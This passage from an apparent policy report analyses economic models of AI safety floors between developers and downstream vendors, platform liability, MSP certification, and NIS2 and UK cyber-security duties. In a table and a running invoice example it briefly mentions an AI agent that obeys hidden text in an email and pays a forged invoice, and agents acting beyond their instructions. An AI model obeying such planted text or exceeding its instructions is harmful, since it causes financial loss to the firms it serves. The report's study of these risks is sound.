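| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Vendor must reach 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.045 |
| The same, and developer must reach 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Vendor must reach 1.2 | 0.10 | 1.10 | 1.2 | 0.59 | 0 |
| Developer must reach 0.6, vendor 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.42 | 0.42 |

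A developer floor of 0.4 is just high enough to repair the damage. A developer that did only the minimum would earn 0.37, slightly less than the 0.375 it would earn at 0.5, so it goes back to 0.5. With a floor of 0.38, it would earn about 0.378 by doing the minimum, so it would do no more than that and the product would stay at 0.9.

A developer that does no safety work saves c0 × b0², which equals s² × r² / (4 × c0), but loses s × r for each unit by which final safety falls. It therefore comes out ahead if the vendor's floor is less than s × r / (4 × c0) below the unregulated level, as long as the vendor can afford to do all the work. That distance is 0.25 here, so any floor between 0.75 and 1.0 makes the product less safe. A floor just above 0.75 does the most harm, reducing safety by about a quarter. Lower floors change nothing. Floors above 1.0 raise safety, but they can leave the vendor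 with nearly all the work and no profit.

Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this form, every fixed split that gives both firms a share has some weak floor that backfires. The same floor can also be weak for one firm and demanding for another. In an example with three downstream firms, where companies invest in both performance and safety, a floor on the downstream firms lowered safety in two of the three products and lowered total safety.

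As the last row of the table shows, both firms would earn more if both invested more in safety. But each gets only half the revenue from its own investment, so neither would keep a promise to invest more. A minimum safety requirement for each firm makes that promise credible. The paper suggests that this could help explain why some companies ask for regulation.

### What if the firms renegotiate?

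The example fixes the split at half each, whereas in the paper the firms bargain over it after they learn the rule and before they invest. In the paper's worked example of a floor that backfires with a bargained split, the floor is 2% below the unregulated level, so safety falls by only 2%.

How the two firms in the example bargain over revenue strongly affects whether lower floors backfire. If they choose the split with the highest combined profit, only floors between about 0.88 and 1.0 backfire. A floor of 0.9 still does, but the developer takes about 89% of the revenue and still supplies 0.45, so the vendor no longer does all the safety work. Under Nash bargaining, a standard rule that picks the split with the highest product of the two profits, the range shrinks to between about 0.93 and 1.0. At 0.9, the firms would cut the developer's share to about 20%, so the developer would gain nothing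 by stopping work and safety would stay at 1.0.

A fixed split may still describe a small vendor's position better. Such a vendor pays the developer's list price and accepts standard terms, and it probably couldn't renegotiate either if a new law gave it more work.

### A model without the backfire

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one developer and several competing downstream firms. AI lowers the firms' costs but also causes accidents, which the firms must pay for. One example is a travel agency whose chatbot gives a customer unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking. The developer does its safety training first. Each firm then bargains over its fee, adds its own safety training and decides how much to sell.

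Each firm in this model tops up the developer's work until the total reaches a target:

target = (β × b × A / λ)^(1/(1+β))

Here b is the accident cost that training can reduce, β is how quickly training reduces it, A is how strongly the firm's profit responds to its costs, and λ is the price of a unit of training. If β is 1 and b × A is 100 times λ, the target is 10. A firm that gets 4 units' worth of safety from the developer adds 6 itself, and one that gets 7 adds 3.

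A safety floor of 9 on these firms changes nothing, because they would reach 10 anyway. A floor of 12 makes them go to 12. The developer doesn't cut back in either case, and Tsoy proves that this holds for any floor as long as the firms keep using the model. A floor on the developer can't lower final safety either, but one set below the firms' target only moves work from them to the developer. Very strict rules could still make firms stop using AI or drive the developer out of the market.

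The developer may still do too little training, because its training helps every firm but it recovers only part of the benefit through fees. Suppose 16 firms have a target of 10, training costs everyone the same, and the developer's contribution to each firm is the square root of the amount of training it does. If the developer captures half the benefit, it contributes 4 and each firm adds 6. Another 48 units of training by the developer would raise its contribution to 8 and save the firms 64 units in total. Safety is 10 either way, so the shortfall wastes money without making the product more dangerous. It would lower safety only if the developer's best contribution were above the firms' target.

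Tsoy finds that the developer invests more if it charges a subscription than if it charges by the token, because a token fee makes firms use the model less, which leaves a smaller gain to share.

### Why the two models disagree

Tsoy attributes the difference to the earlier paper's simple quadratic costs and its lack of a direct model of competition and bargaining, but when the firms agree on payment seems to matter more. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the firms agree on a percentage before anyone invests, so once the vendor's floor binds, the developer can stop work without lowering its percentage. In Tsoy's model, the firms bargain after seeing what the developer did, and a firm that has to do more of the training itself will pay the developer less.

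Changing the payment alone removes the backfire from the first example. Suppose the developer invests first, and the two firms then use a fixed fee to split equally whatever the deal is worth from that point on. The vendor now keeps all the revenue from its own work, so it adds 1.0 instead of 0.5. The developer still supplies 0.5, and the product reaches 1.5. Suppose a law then sets a floor of 1.4 for the vendor. If the developer did nothing, the vendor would have to do so much work that the deal would be worth only 0.42, and the developer would get 0.21. If the developer supplies 0.5, it gets 0.5 in fees and keeps 0.375 after its costs, so it still invests. This version has quadratic costs and no competition, so neither can be the cause of the backfire.

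Real payments have features of both models. A list price stays the same when one vendor has more work to do, which makes the backfire more likely. But a vendor can move to another developer, and Gray Swan's tests found large differences in how well models resist hostile text. A developer whose model became less resistant would lose customers or have to cut its price, which makes the backfire less likely.

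Tsoy's result also depends on who pays for accidents. If the firms bore only a quarter of the cost that training can reduce, their target in the example would fall from 10 to 5. A floor of 9 would then bind and nearly double the product's safety. Minimum standards are therefore most useful where the harm falls on outsiders, or where the firm couldn't pay for it. Tsoy finds that investment wouldn't change if the law merely moved part of the existing cost from the firms to the developer, because the developer would charge higher fees. This result assumes the developer can negotiate each firm's safety work along with its fee, which would be hard through a wholesale distributor and its thousands of MSPs.

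Tsoy explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks. The model covers smaller errors that more training data steadily reduces, and its accident costs grow in proportion to use. It doesn't cover a single failure that bankrupts the firms responsible or kills people who never used the product, so its reassuring result about weak floors can't guide rules meant to prevent such disasters. Laufer and colleagues combine every kind of harm into one safety score, which doesn't distinguish offensive chatbot responses from lethal failures.

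### Firms that can only choose, refuse or warn

Both models need a downstream firm that can improve the product. Agent vendors and integrators can, and an MSP can to some extent, for example by adding a payment limit. Both models also assume that downstream work never makes the product less safe. This is too optimistic, because further training can weaken an AI model's refusals, a problem that *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) tries to fix in open-weight models.

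A marketplace, a wholesale distributor or a reseller without services of its own can't make a product safer. It can only refuse to sell it or warn customers about it. In Laufer and colleagues' model, a minimum safety rule works surprisingly well for such a firm. Suppose a reseller takes the vendor's place in the first example, with the same half share but no ability to add safety. Without a rule, the developer supplies a safety level of 0.5, and customers get the same. If every reseller must refuse products below 0.8, the developer has to reach 0.8 to sell anything. It complies because it still makes a small profit of 0.08. Since nobody downstream can add the missing safety, the rule no longer backfires, and a duty on the reseller works like a duty on the developer.

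The result weakens quickly if the developer has other ways to sell. Suppose the resellers with this duty bring in only 5% of its sales. The developer would earn 0.08 by meeting their standard and about 0.113 by ignoring them and selling elsewhere. In this example, the refusing resellers would need to account for more than a fifth of its sales before it would meet their standard. One MSP's refusal would have little effect, but a large distributor's or a cloud marketplace's might be enough.

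A marketplace that refuses a product also has to keep it from being relisted. In 2019 the *Wall Street Journal* found at least 157 items for sale on Amazon that the company said it had banned. Within two weeks of the first removals or changes, at least 130 items with the same violations had reappeared, some from the same vendors, according to *Holding Amazon Liable as a Seller of Defective Goods*. An agent vendor could relist software under a new name even more easily than a merchant can relist a physical product.

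The biggest thing the example leaves out is that a real reseller has to test to tell 0.8 from 0.5. *Holding Platforms Liable* (Hua and Spier, 2024) comes closer to this case, with a platform that hosts both safe and harmful sellers and can't tell which are which, though the sellers themselves know. The platform can raise its fee, which drives out harmful sellers if they have less to gain from staying than safe ones do. Otherwise it can pay for audits, which catch each harmful seller with some probability.

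In the basic version of the model, the platform audits only if a harmful seller costs it more than the seller pays. Suppose a distributor earns €50 a year on each installed agent, and a bad agent causes an expected loss of €400. If the distributor bears none of the loss, it has no reason to look for bad agents. If it bears 10%, or €40, it still makes €10 by keeping one. Testing starts to make sense only when it bears more than 12.5%, or €50.

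Hua and Spier find that liability is unnecessary if customers see how carefully a platform tests and take all the possible harm into account. Customers then pay less on a careless platform, which supplies the missing incentive. The accounting firm's office manager can't see what tests a distributor runs, and may not count the harm to a supplier whose bill goes unpaid. Under those conditions, liability is useful in Hua and Spier's model, but a platform that bears too much of the loss may spend more on audits than they are worth to society. Spier (2023) showed in a presentation that two very similar competing platforms may need no liability if users care about safety and a higher fee is enough to drive out the harmful sellers.

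A duty on a firm that can't improve the product may backfire by weakening the incentives of the firms that can. *Should Platforms be Held Liable for Defective Third-Party Goods?* (Zennyo, 2023) finds that a platform's liability reduces its sellers' investment in safety. This is compatible with Hua and Spier's result. In Zennyo's model, the platform takes over part of what the sellers would have paid, so they have less to lose, whereas in Hua and Spier's, the platform pays for harm that the sellers couldn't cover anyway, so the sellers keep their own incentives. A rule for distributors should therefore add to the agent vendor's responsibility without replacing any of it.

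A distributor can choose products badly even when it is under no duty. *Pricing, Matching, and Bundling* (2026) models a platform that buys products under exclusive contracts and resells them. In the model, if only sellers know the quality of their products, those with lower-quality products are more likely to end up on the platform, because a seller with an excellent product can do well alone and so asks for more. Agent vendors rarely sign exclusive contracts, which weakens the comparison, but a distributor that offers every vendor the same margin could face a similar problem.

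The order in which a marketplace lists products also matters. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) simulates sellers that learn to manipulate their product descriptions. When the platform ranked products by quality, better sellers won far more often (a correlation of 0.76), and manipulation backfired. When sellers could bid for position, manipulation became a substitute for quality. A vendor's return on safety work may therefore depend on a ranking formula it doesn't control, and on whether the partner payments behind a recommendation are tied to safety.

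The firm that should warn a customer about a failure may be the one at fault. *Outsourcing Information Security* models a company that hires one managed security firm both to prevent breaches and to detect them. That firm has a significant disincentive to look for breaches, probably because each one it finds is evidence that its prevention failed. Similarly, an MSP that set the invoice agent's permissions has a reason not to check the payments closely. Hiring a second firm to detect breaches eases this problem, but it creates other conflicts of interest and would be expensive for a company of 40 people.

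*Information security outsourcing with system interdependency and mandatory security requirement* (Hui, Hui and Yue, 2012) finds that a mandatory requirement makes a managed security firm work harder but also leads it to serve more clients, a response that neither AI model includes. The paper's model includes the risk of connecting clients' systems through one firm. If the same held for AI agents, a safety standard could make each installation safer while increasing the number of customers a single mistake would affect.

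A proper model of a reseller would combine features of the papers above, none of which has them all. Safety would be hidden until somebody paid to test for it, and the developer would respond to lost sales according to how much of its market the reseller controlled. Customers could buy elsewhere and might ignore a warning. The reseller would lose its commission if it refused to sell a product. The developer could also improve its product, which Hua and Spier's basic version does not allow.

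### Is there evidence from real companies?

Nobody seems to have tested Laufer and colleagues' result or Tsoy's on real AI companies. Both papers consist of proofs and calculations. Laufer and colleagues solved 49,686 versions of their two-attribute game, varying the floors and the revenue split, but every version uses the same set of assumptions, so the results can't show whether those assumptions are true.

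The closest indirect evidence on whether vendors add safety work to what they receive is that most of the agents Staufer and colleagues examined had no published results from the company's own safety tests. This fits somewhat poorly with Tsoy's firms, which carefully work towards a safety target because accidents cost them money. It is weak evidence, though, since a vendor can test an agent without publishing the results. The same study notes that the companies behind agents often control only some of the parts, such as the design but not the model, so a vendor may be unable to add safety work even if it wants to.

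The two models make different predictions that a researcher could check after a rule for downstream firms takes effect. If the backfire is real, products that were safer than the new minimum should fall and cluster at it, while the AI models underneath them get worse or improve more slowly than before. On Tsoy's account, products already above the minimum should stay where they are. A researcher would need test results from before the rule for both the bare model and the finished agent, and few vendors publish results for the finished agent.

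## Regulating and certifying intermediaries directly

A government that wants safer AI agents can't inspect every 40-person business that uses one, but it can put duties on the firms that supply and run the agents. A regulatory intermediary is a private firm that the state uses to regulate many other people or businesses. Airlines, for example, check passengers' identities and refuse boarding to some, and banks keep records on their customers and block suspicious payments. The accounting firm in the invoice example is also an intermediary, because UK and Irish law requires accountants to verify their clients' identities and report suspected money laundering.

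*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to the companies that rent out computing power for AI. These companies would protect models from theft, log how much computing each customer uses, and verify who each customer is and whether it is training a large model or running one. They would also cut off customers that break the rules.

Cloud companies suit this role because there are few of them (Heim and colleagues name nine of the largest) and each serves many AI firms. They already measure computing use for billing, and that data would probably be enough to tell training from ordinary use, but not to show whether a developer had run a particular safety test. Heim and colleagues' scheme is a conceptual model limited to the most advanced AI, where a single customer's computing can cost tens of millions of dollars or more.

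The scheme also leaves out services that offer ready-made models, such as the one the invoice agent's vendor uses. Ansari argues that the same reasoning covers these services because the same companies run them. But an identity check designed for a few customers with long training runs would have to handle vast numbers of small automated requests, and monitoring those intrudes much more on people's privacy.

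### From nine cloud companies to 12,867 MSPs

Frontier Economics counted 12,867 MSPs in the UK, most of them with fewer than ten staff. If one inspector could make 200 one-day visits a year, a regulator would need about 64 inspectors to visit every MSP annually.

For the invoice agent, an MSP would be a better record-keeper and enforcer than a cloud company, because it knows what the agent is allowed to do and can shut it off for one customer. It would be a worse verifier, because reporting a wrong payment may expose its own failure to set a limit, whereas a cloud company that reports an illegal training run exposes someone else's breach. A customer that dislikes the checks can also change MSPs far more easily than a developer can find another data centre with tens of thousands of chips.

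The example of accountants shows that a state can rely on thousands of small firms to carry out checks, but also that somebody has to supervise them. In the UK, professional bodies have supervised many accountants' checks for money laundering. In 2019 the office that oversees these bodies reported that about a quarter of them did no such supervision, and in October 2025 the government announced that it would transfer the role to the Financial Conduct Authority, a public regulator.

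### What NIS2 and the UK Bill require

Two laws regulate MSPs directly, and both concern cyber security. One is NIS2 (Directive (EU) 2022/2555), which is among several EU laws that can apply to AI agents, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Agentic AI and cybersecurity* (2026). EU countries had to write it into national law by October 2024. In May 2025 the European Commission formally warned 19 of them, including Ireland, for failing to do so fully.

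The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill is not yet law. The House of Commons considered the House of Lords' amendments on November 24, 2026, and the Bill returns to the Lords on December 7, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). Even after it passes, managed service providers will have no new duties until ministers make further regulations.

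| | NIS2 | UK Bill |
|---|---|---|
| MSPs covered | Those that install, manage, operate or maintain customers' IT | Those that manage customers' IT continuously, with access to their systems |
| General size exemption | Fewer than 50 staff and turnover up to €10 million | The same |
| First incident report | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours |
| Fuller report | Within 72 hours, then a final report within a month | Within 72 hours |
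| Customers | Must hear of incidents likely to affect their service, where appropriate | Must hear if the incident has probably harmed them |
| Highest fine | At least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover for large MSPs; €7 million or 1.4% for medium-sized ones | £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover in the version introduced in 2025 |

For each fine, the maximum is the larger of the two figures.

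Under NIS2, an MSP must manage risks to its systems, including by handling incidents, keeping backups, controlling access and considering the security of its direct suppliers. An MSP that installs the invoice agent should therefore check how well the agent vendor protects its own systems. NIS2 also requires the MSP's directors to approve these measures and lets countries hold them liable for failures.

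The UK duties would be similar. The UK government's *Relevant managed service providers* (2025), a factsheet on the Bill, justifies them partly by citing a 2024 attack in which hackers reached the Ministry of Defence's payroll through an MSP and put about 270,000 people's data at risk. According to the factsheet, the Bill's MSP rules don't cover integrators that install a system but don't manage it afterwards, or companies that only sell software. NIS2's definition mentions installation, so it could cover those integrators in the EU.

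SCL's *UK Cybersecurity Reform* reports that the government expects the Bill to cover about 500 to 1,000 MSPs, which is lower than most of the range Frontier Economics estimated. The MSP in the invoice example would probably not be covered, because it could operate with fewer than 50 people. If one technician can look after 200 users, it needs 24 technicians for its 4,800 users.

A regulator could still designate a small MSP as a "critical supplier". Cyber Exchange's *What are the key areas of focus* lists the conditions, including a likely significant impact on the economy or on daily life in some part of the UK. An MSP that serves 120 accounting firms would struggle to meet that test. A wholesale distributor might meet it more easily if hundreds of regulated MSPs controlled their customers' agents through its console, because one fault in the console could disrupt all of them.

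### Does an agent's mistake count as an incident?

NIS2 defines an incident as an event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data, or of services that run on a network. The definition doesn't require an attacker, so it covers some of the harm an AI agent can do without a security breach, but much of that harm falls outside it.

| What the agent does | Does it fit the definition? |
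|---|---|
| Deletes a customer's live database by mistake | Yes, the data are no longer available |
| Emails confidential files to the wrong person | Yes, the data are no longer confidential |
| Obeys hidden text in an email and pays a forged invoice | Arguably, because a stranger steered the service, though the systems and data are intact |
| Pays a genuine bill twice | Probably not |
| Rejects nearly every job applicant over 55 | No |

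An MSP has to report an incident only if it is significant, and a 2024 Commission regulation sets several thresholds for significance. One is a loss of more than €500,000 or 5% of the MSP's annual turnover, whichever is lower, but only the MSP's own direct losses count. If 120 customers each lost €80,000 to a forged invoice, the €9.6 million total might not count until the customers claimed it back from the MSP.

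Another threshold applies when an event compromises data for more than 5% of a service's users. If all 120 customers are the same size and an agent deletes files by mistake, the MSP would exceed this threshold if the mistake affected seven customers, but not if it affected one. The regulation therefore covers the failure of a shared template better than a series of separate mistakes.

Later regulations will set the UK's thresholds. According to Business Quarter, the Bill would cover significant incidents that affect a system's security even if they don't immediately disrupt a service. *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reports that the government broadened the reporting test further in September 2026. The conditions for critical suppliers refer to incidents that affect the "operation or security" of systems. If the final test for MSPs uses the same words, an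 MSP might have to report an AI agent's misbehaviour because it affected a system's operation, even if nobody had broken in.

British ministers have started to plan for such cases. In October, the minister for AI told Parliament in a written statement, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), that the country must prepare for agents that "act beyond their instructions", and promised a specialist team to respond to major incidents. The same month, the government proposed a new clause for the Bill that would give it wide discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products, according to a critical report, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026). Those powers would apply to the companies that make AI, not to MSPs.

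### Must a cloud reseller know its customers?

Apart from export controls, no general rule in the US, the UK or the EU seems to require cloud resellers to verify their customers' identities. The US came closest in January 2024, when the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and report any that trained very capable models. Heim and colleagues saw this as the start of the record-keeping role they had in mind and wanted to extend it to domestic customers.

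The proposal would have required American cloud companies to make their foreign resellers run the same checks, and to stop dealing with any that refused. The government has since revoked the executive order behind the reporting duty, and it does not seem to have issued a final version of the rule.

Such a rule would help investigators trace a customer who used a rented model to write malware, but it wouldn't help with the forged invoice, because the forger isn't a customer of anyone in the chain.

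### The industry's own standard

GTIA, the trade association for firms that sell and manage IT, wants to write standards for MSPs before governments do. Its chief executive, Dan Wensley, says in CRN's *GTIA CEO* that anybody can set up as an MSP and that if the industry doesn't agree on standards, "they will be forced upon us". He hopes governments will eventually adopt the industry's version.

GTIA's Managed Intelligence Alliance held its first meeting on November 23, 2026. According to ChannelBuzz.ca's *Who's accountable when managed AI goes wrong?* (2026), Pax8 is the charter member, Rob Rae of Pax8 chairs the group, and the founding members include Microsoft and the security company CrowdStrike. A council of 11 vendors and MSPs sets the alliance's direction. A technical committee, which GTIA expects to be mostly MSPs, will draft the standards through eight to 12 working groups. The alliance's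 director, Carlo Brayda, hopes for a first standard around October 2027 and expects real adoption to take another six months.

GTIA will develop MSP accreditation with the Consortium for Responsible IT Services, which it runs with a research institute at Texas A&M University. The consortium is working on self-regulation for IT services in general, according to Channel Insider, while the alliance covers managed AI. GTIA doesn't seem to have announced who will audit MSPs, what an audit will test, or whether an MSP can lose its accreditation, and these details will largely determine whether the scheme protects customers.

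A standard could fix a lot in how MSPs govern their own use of AI. Wensley told GTIA's 2026 conference that 97% of MSPs say they use AI internally but only 20% have "real governance around it", according to RCPmag's *GTIA Launches Tremendous AI Initiative for MSP Education & Support* (2026), an enthusiastic opinion column. GTIA benefits if the gap looks wide, and the 20% figure depends on what counts as "real" governance. Even so, many small businesses rely on an MSP to govern their AI when that MSP has no rules for its own.

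AWS will get there first, because its new checklist for MSPs applies about nine months before GTIA's target.

Brayda says the alliance will draw on ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard, but that the standard wasn't designed for the work MSPs do for small businesses. To be certified, a company must convince an auditor that it has a system for managing AI, with policies, named responsibilities, risk assessments and regular reviews. The standard's controls include dividing responsibilities among the company, its suppliers and its customers, which could resolve some of the confusion over who checks the invoice agent's payments. But the auditor doesn't test how often an agent obeys a forged email, and the company chooses which parts of its business to certify. Before relying on an MSP's certificate, a customer should check that it covers the agents the MSP runs for customers.

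### Does certification reduce harm?

Nobody seems to have measured whether certifying MSPs reduces their customers' losses. The closest evidence concerns Cyber Essentials, a UK government scheme that certifies a few basic protections such as firewalls and prompt updates. *Basic Cyber Hygiene* (Such et al., 2019) tested these protections against 200 known vulnerabilities on networks modelled on those of small businesses, and found that they at least partly blocked nearly all of them. This is evidence that the protections work, but not that certified firms keep them switched on.

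The British government reports that organisations with the Cyber Essentials controls make 92% fewer insurance claims. Some of that gap probably exists because firms that volunteer for a security check are likely to be more careful already.

Certification can also attract untrustworthy firms. Edelman (2011), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications and Search Results*, found that websites certified by TRUSTe, the best-known privacy seal scheme, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as uncertified ones. Edelman argues that TRUSTe checked little, so its seal was most useful to sites that had trouble earning trust honestly. If GTIA accredits any MSP that pays a fee and fills in a form, its badge could attract untrustworthy firms too.

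Who pays the auditor also matters. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories went on to pollute less. GTIA could copy this design by collecting audit fees itself and assigning auditors at random.

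There is stronger evidence for surprise inspections than for certificates. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 Californian workplaces picked at random for inspection with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not picked. Injuries fell by 9.4% and their cost by 26% at the inspected workplaces relative to the others. An agent's mistakes are harder to count than injuries because many go unnoticed, so the effect of inspecting MSPs could be smaller or just harder to see.

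GTIA could test whether accreditation reduces customer losses if it had more applicants than auditors could assess in the first year and used a lottery to decide who went first. Suppose 2% of customers a year suffer a serious loss from an agent, and accreditation halves that rate. If losses were independent, a study would need about 2,300 customers in each group to detect the difference reliably. But customers of the same MSP tend to suffer losses together. With 120 customers per MSP and a modest correlation of 0.05 between their losses, the study would need about 16,000 customers in each group, or roughly 134 MSPs.

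### Objections to regulating MSPs

Cost is the most obvious objection, since an audit costs a small MSP nearly as much as a larger one. If an audit costs £12,000 a year and each customer pays £20,000, an MSP with 120 customers could recover the cost by raising prices by 0.5%, while one with ten customers would have to raise them by 6%. Exempting small MSPs would avoid this, but it would also exempt most of the firms that look after small businesses.

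Counting staff is also becoming a worse way to decide who is exempt. If AI agents take over routine support and each technician can handle 400 users, the MSP in the example would need 12 technicians instead of 24. It would fall further below the 50-person limit but could still harm just as many customers. A limit based on how many customers' systems an MSP can administer would match the risk more closely.

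The duties could also grow with that number. Even the smallest MSP could register and report serious incidents without paying for an audit. Since 2021, Louisiana has required MSPs that serve its public bodies to register with the state and to report cyber incidents affecting those bodies within 24 hours. A register would also give governments a reliable count of MSPs.

Self-regulation has a different weakness, which is that vendors help write the rules. Pax8 sells both agents and a console for governing them, and its representative chairs the group that will define good governance. A standard could end up requiring features that Pax8's and Microsoft's products already have. GTIA's safeguards are that MSPs should dominate the technical committee and that any member can comment on drafts. Customers and their insurers, who bear the losses, don't seem to have seats on the council. Giving them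 seats would be an easy improvement, as would requiring the alliance to publish the test results behind each accreditation.

The case for letting the industry go first is that it knows how MSPs work and can revise a standard faster than a parliament can amend a law. Ansari cites work by Williams and co-authors that similarly supports trying voluntary guidance and duties on developers before directly regulating firms that adapt other companies' models. A government could wait for GTIA's standard and adopt the parts that prove useful, as Wensley wants. The drawback of waiting until late 2027 is that MSPs are already installing agents.

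Regulation may also drive customers from MSPs to competitors that none of the schemes described here would cover. Nancy Hammervik, GTIA's chief channel officer, told RCPmag that MSPs already face unexpected competitors, such as an accountant's intern who builds an inventory system with AI agents.

A rule that makes MSPs safer can still raise overall risk if it drives too many customers to manage their agents alone. In the earlier invented example, a small firm had a 10% chance of a serious loss each year if it managed an agent alone and about 3% with an MSP. If a new rule cuts the 3% to 2%, the average risk falls unless more than one customer in eight leaves its MSP. A rule that raises prices by 0.5% is unlikely to drive away that many, but one that raises them by 6% for customers of the smallest MSPs might.

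Customers who leave their MSP still depend on a cloud platform and an agent vendor, so a government could give those companies some duties, such as account checks and safe default settings. But neither can review the accounting firm's payments and notice one that makes no sense. If the firm has no MSP, one of its 40 staff has to do that.
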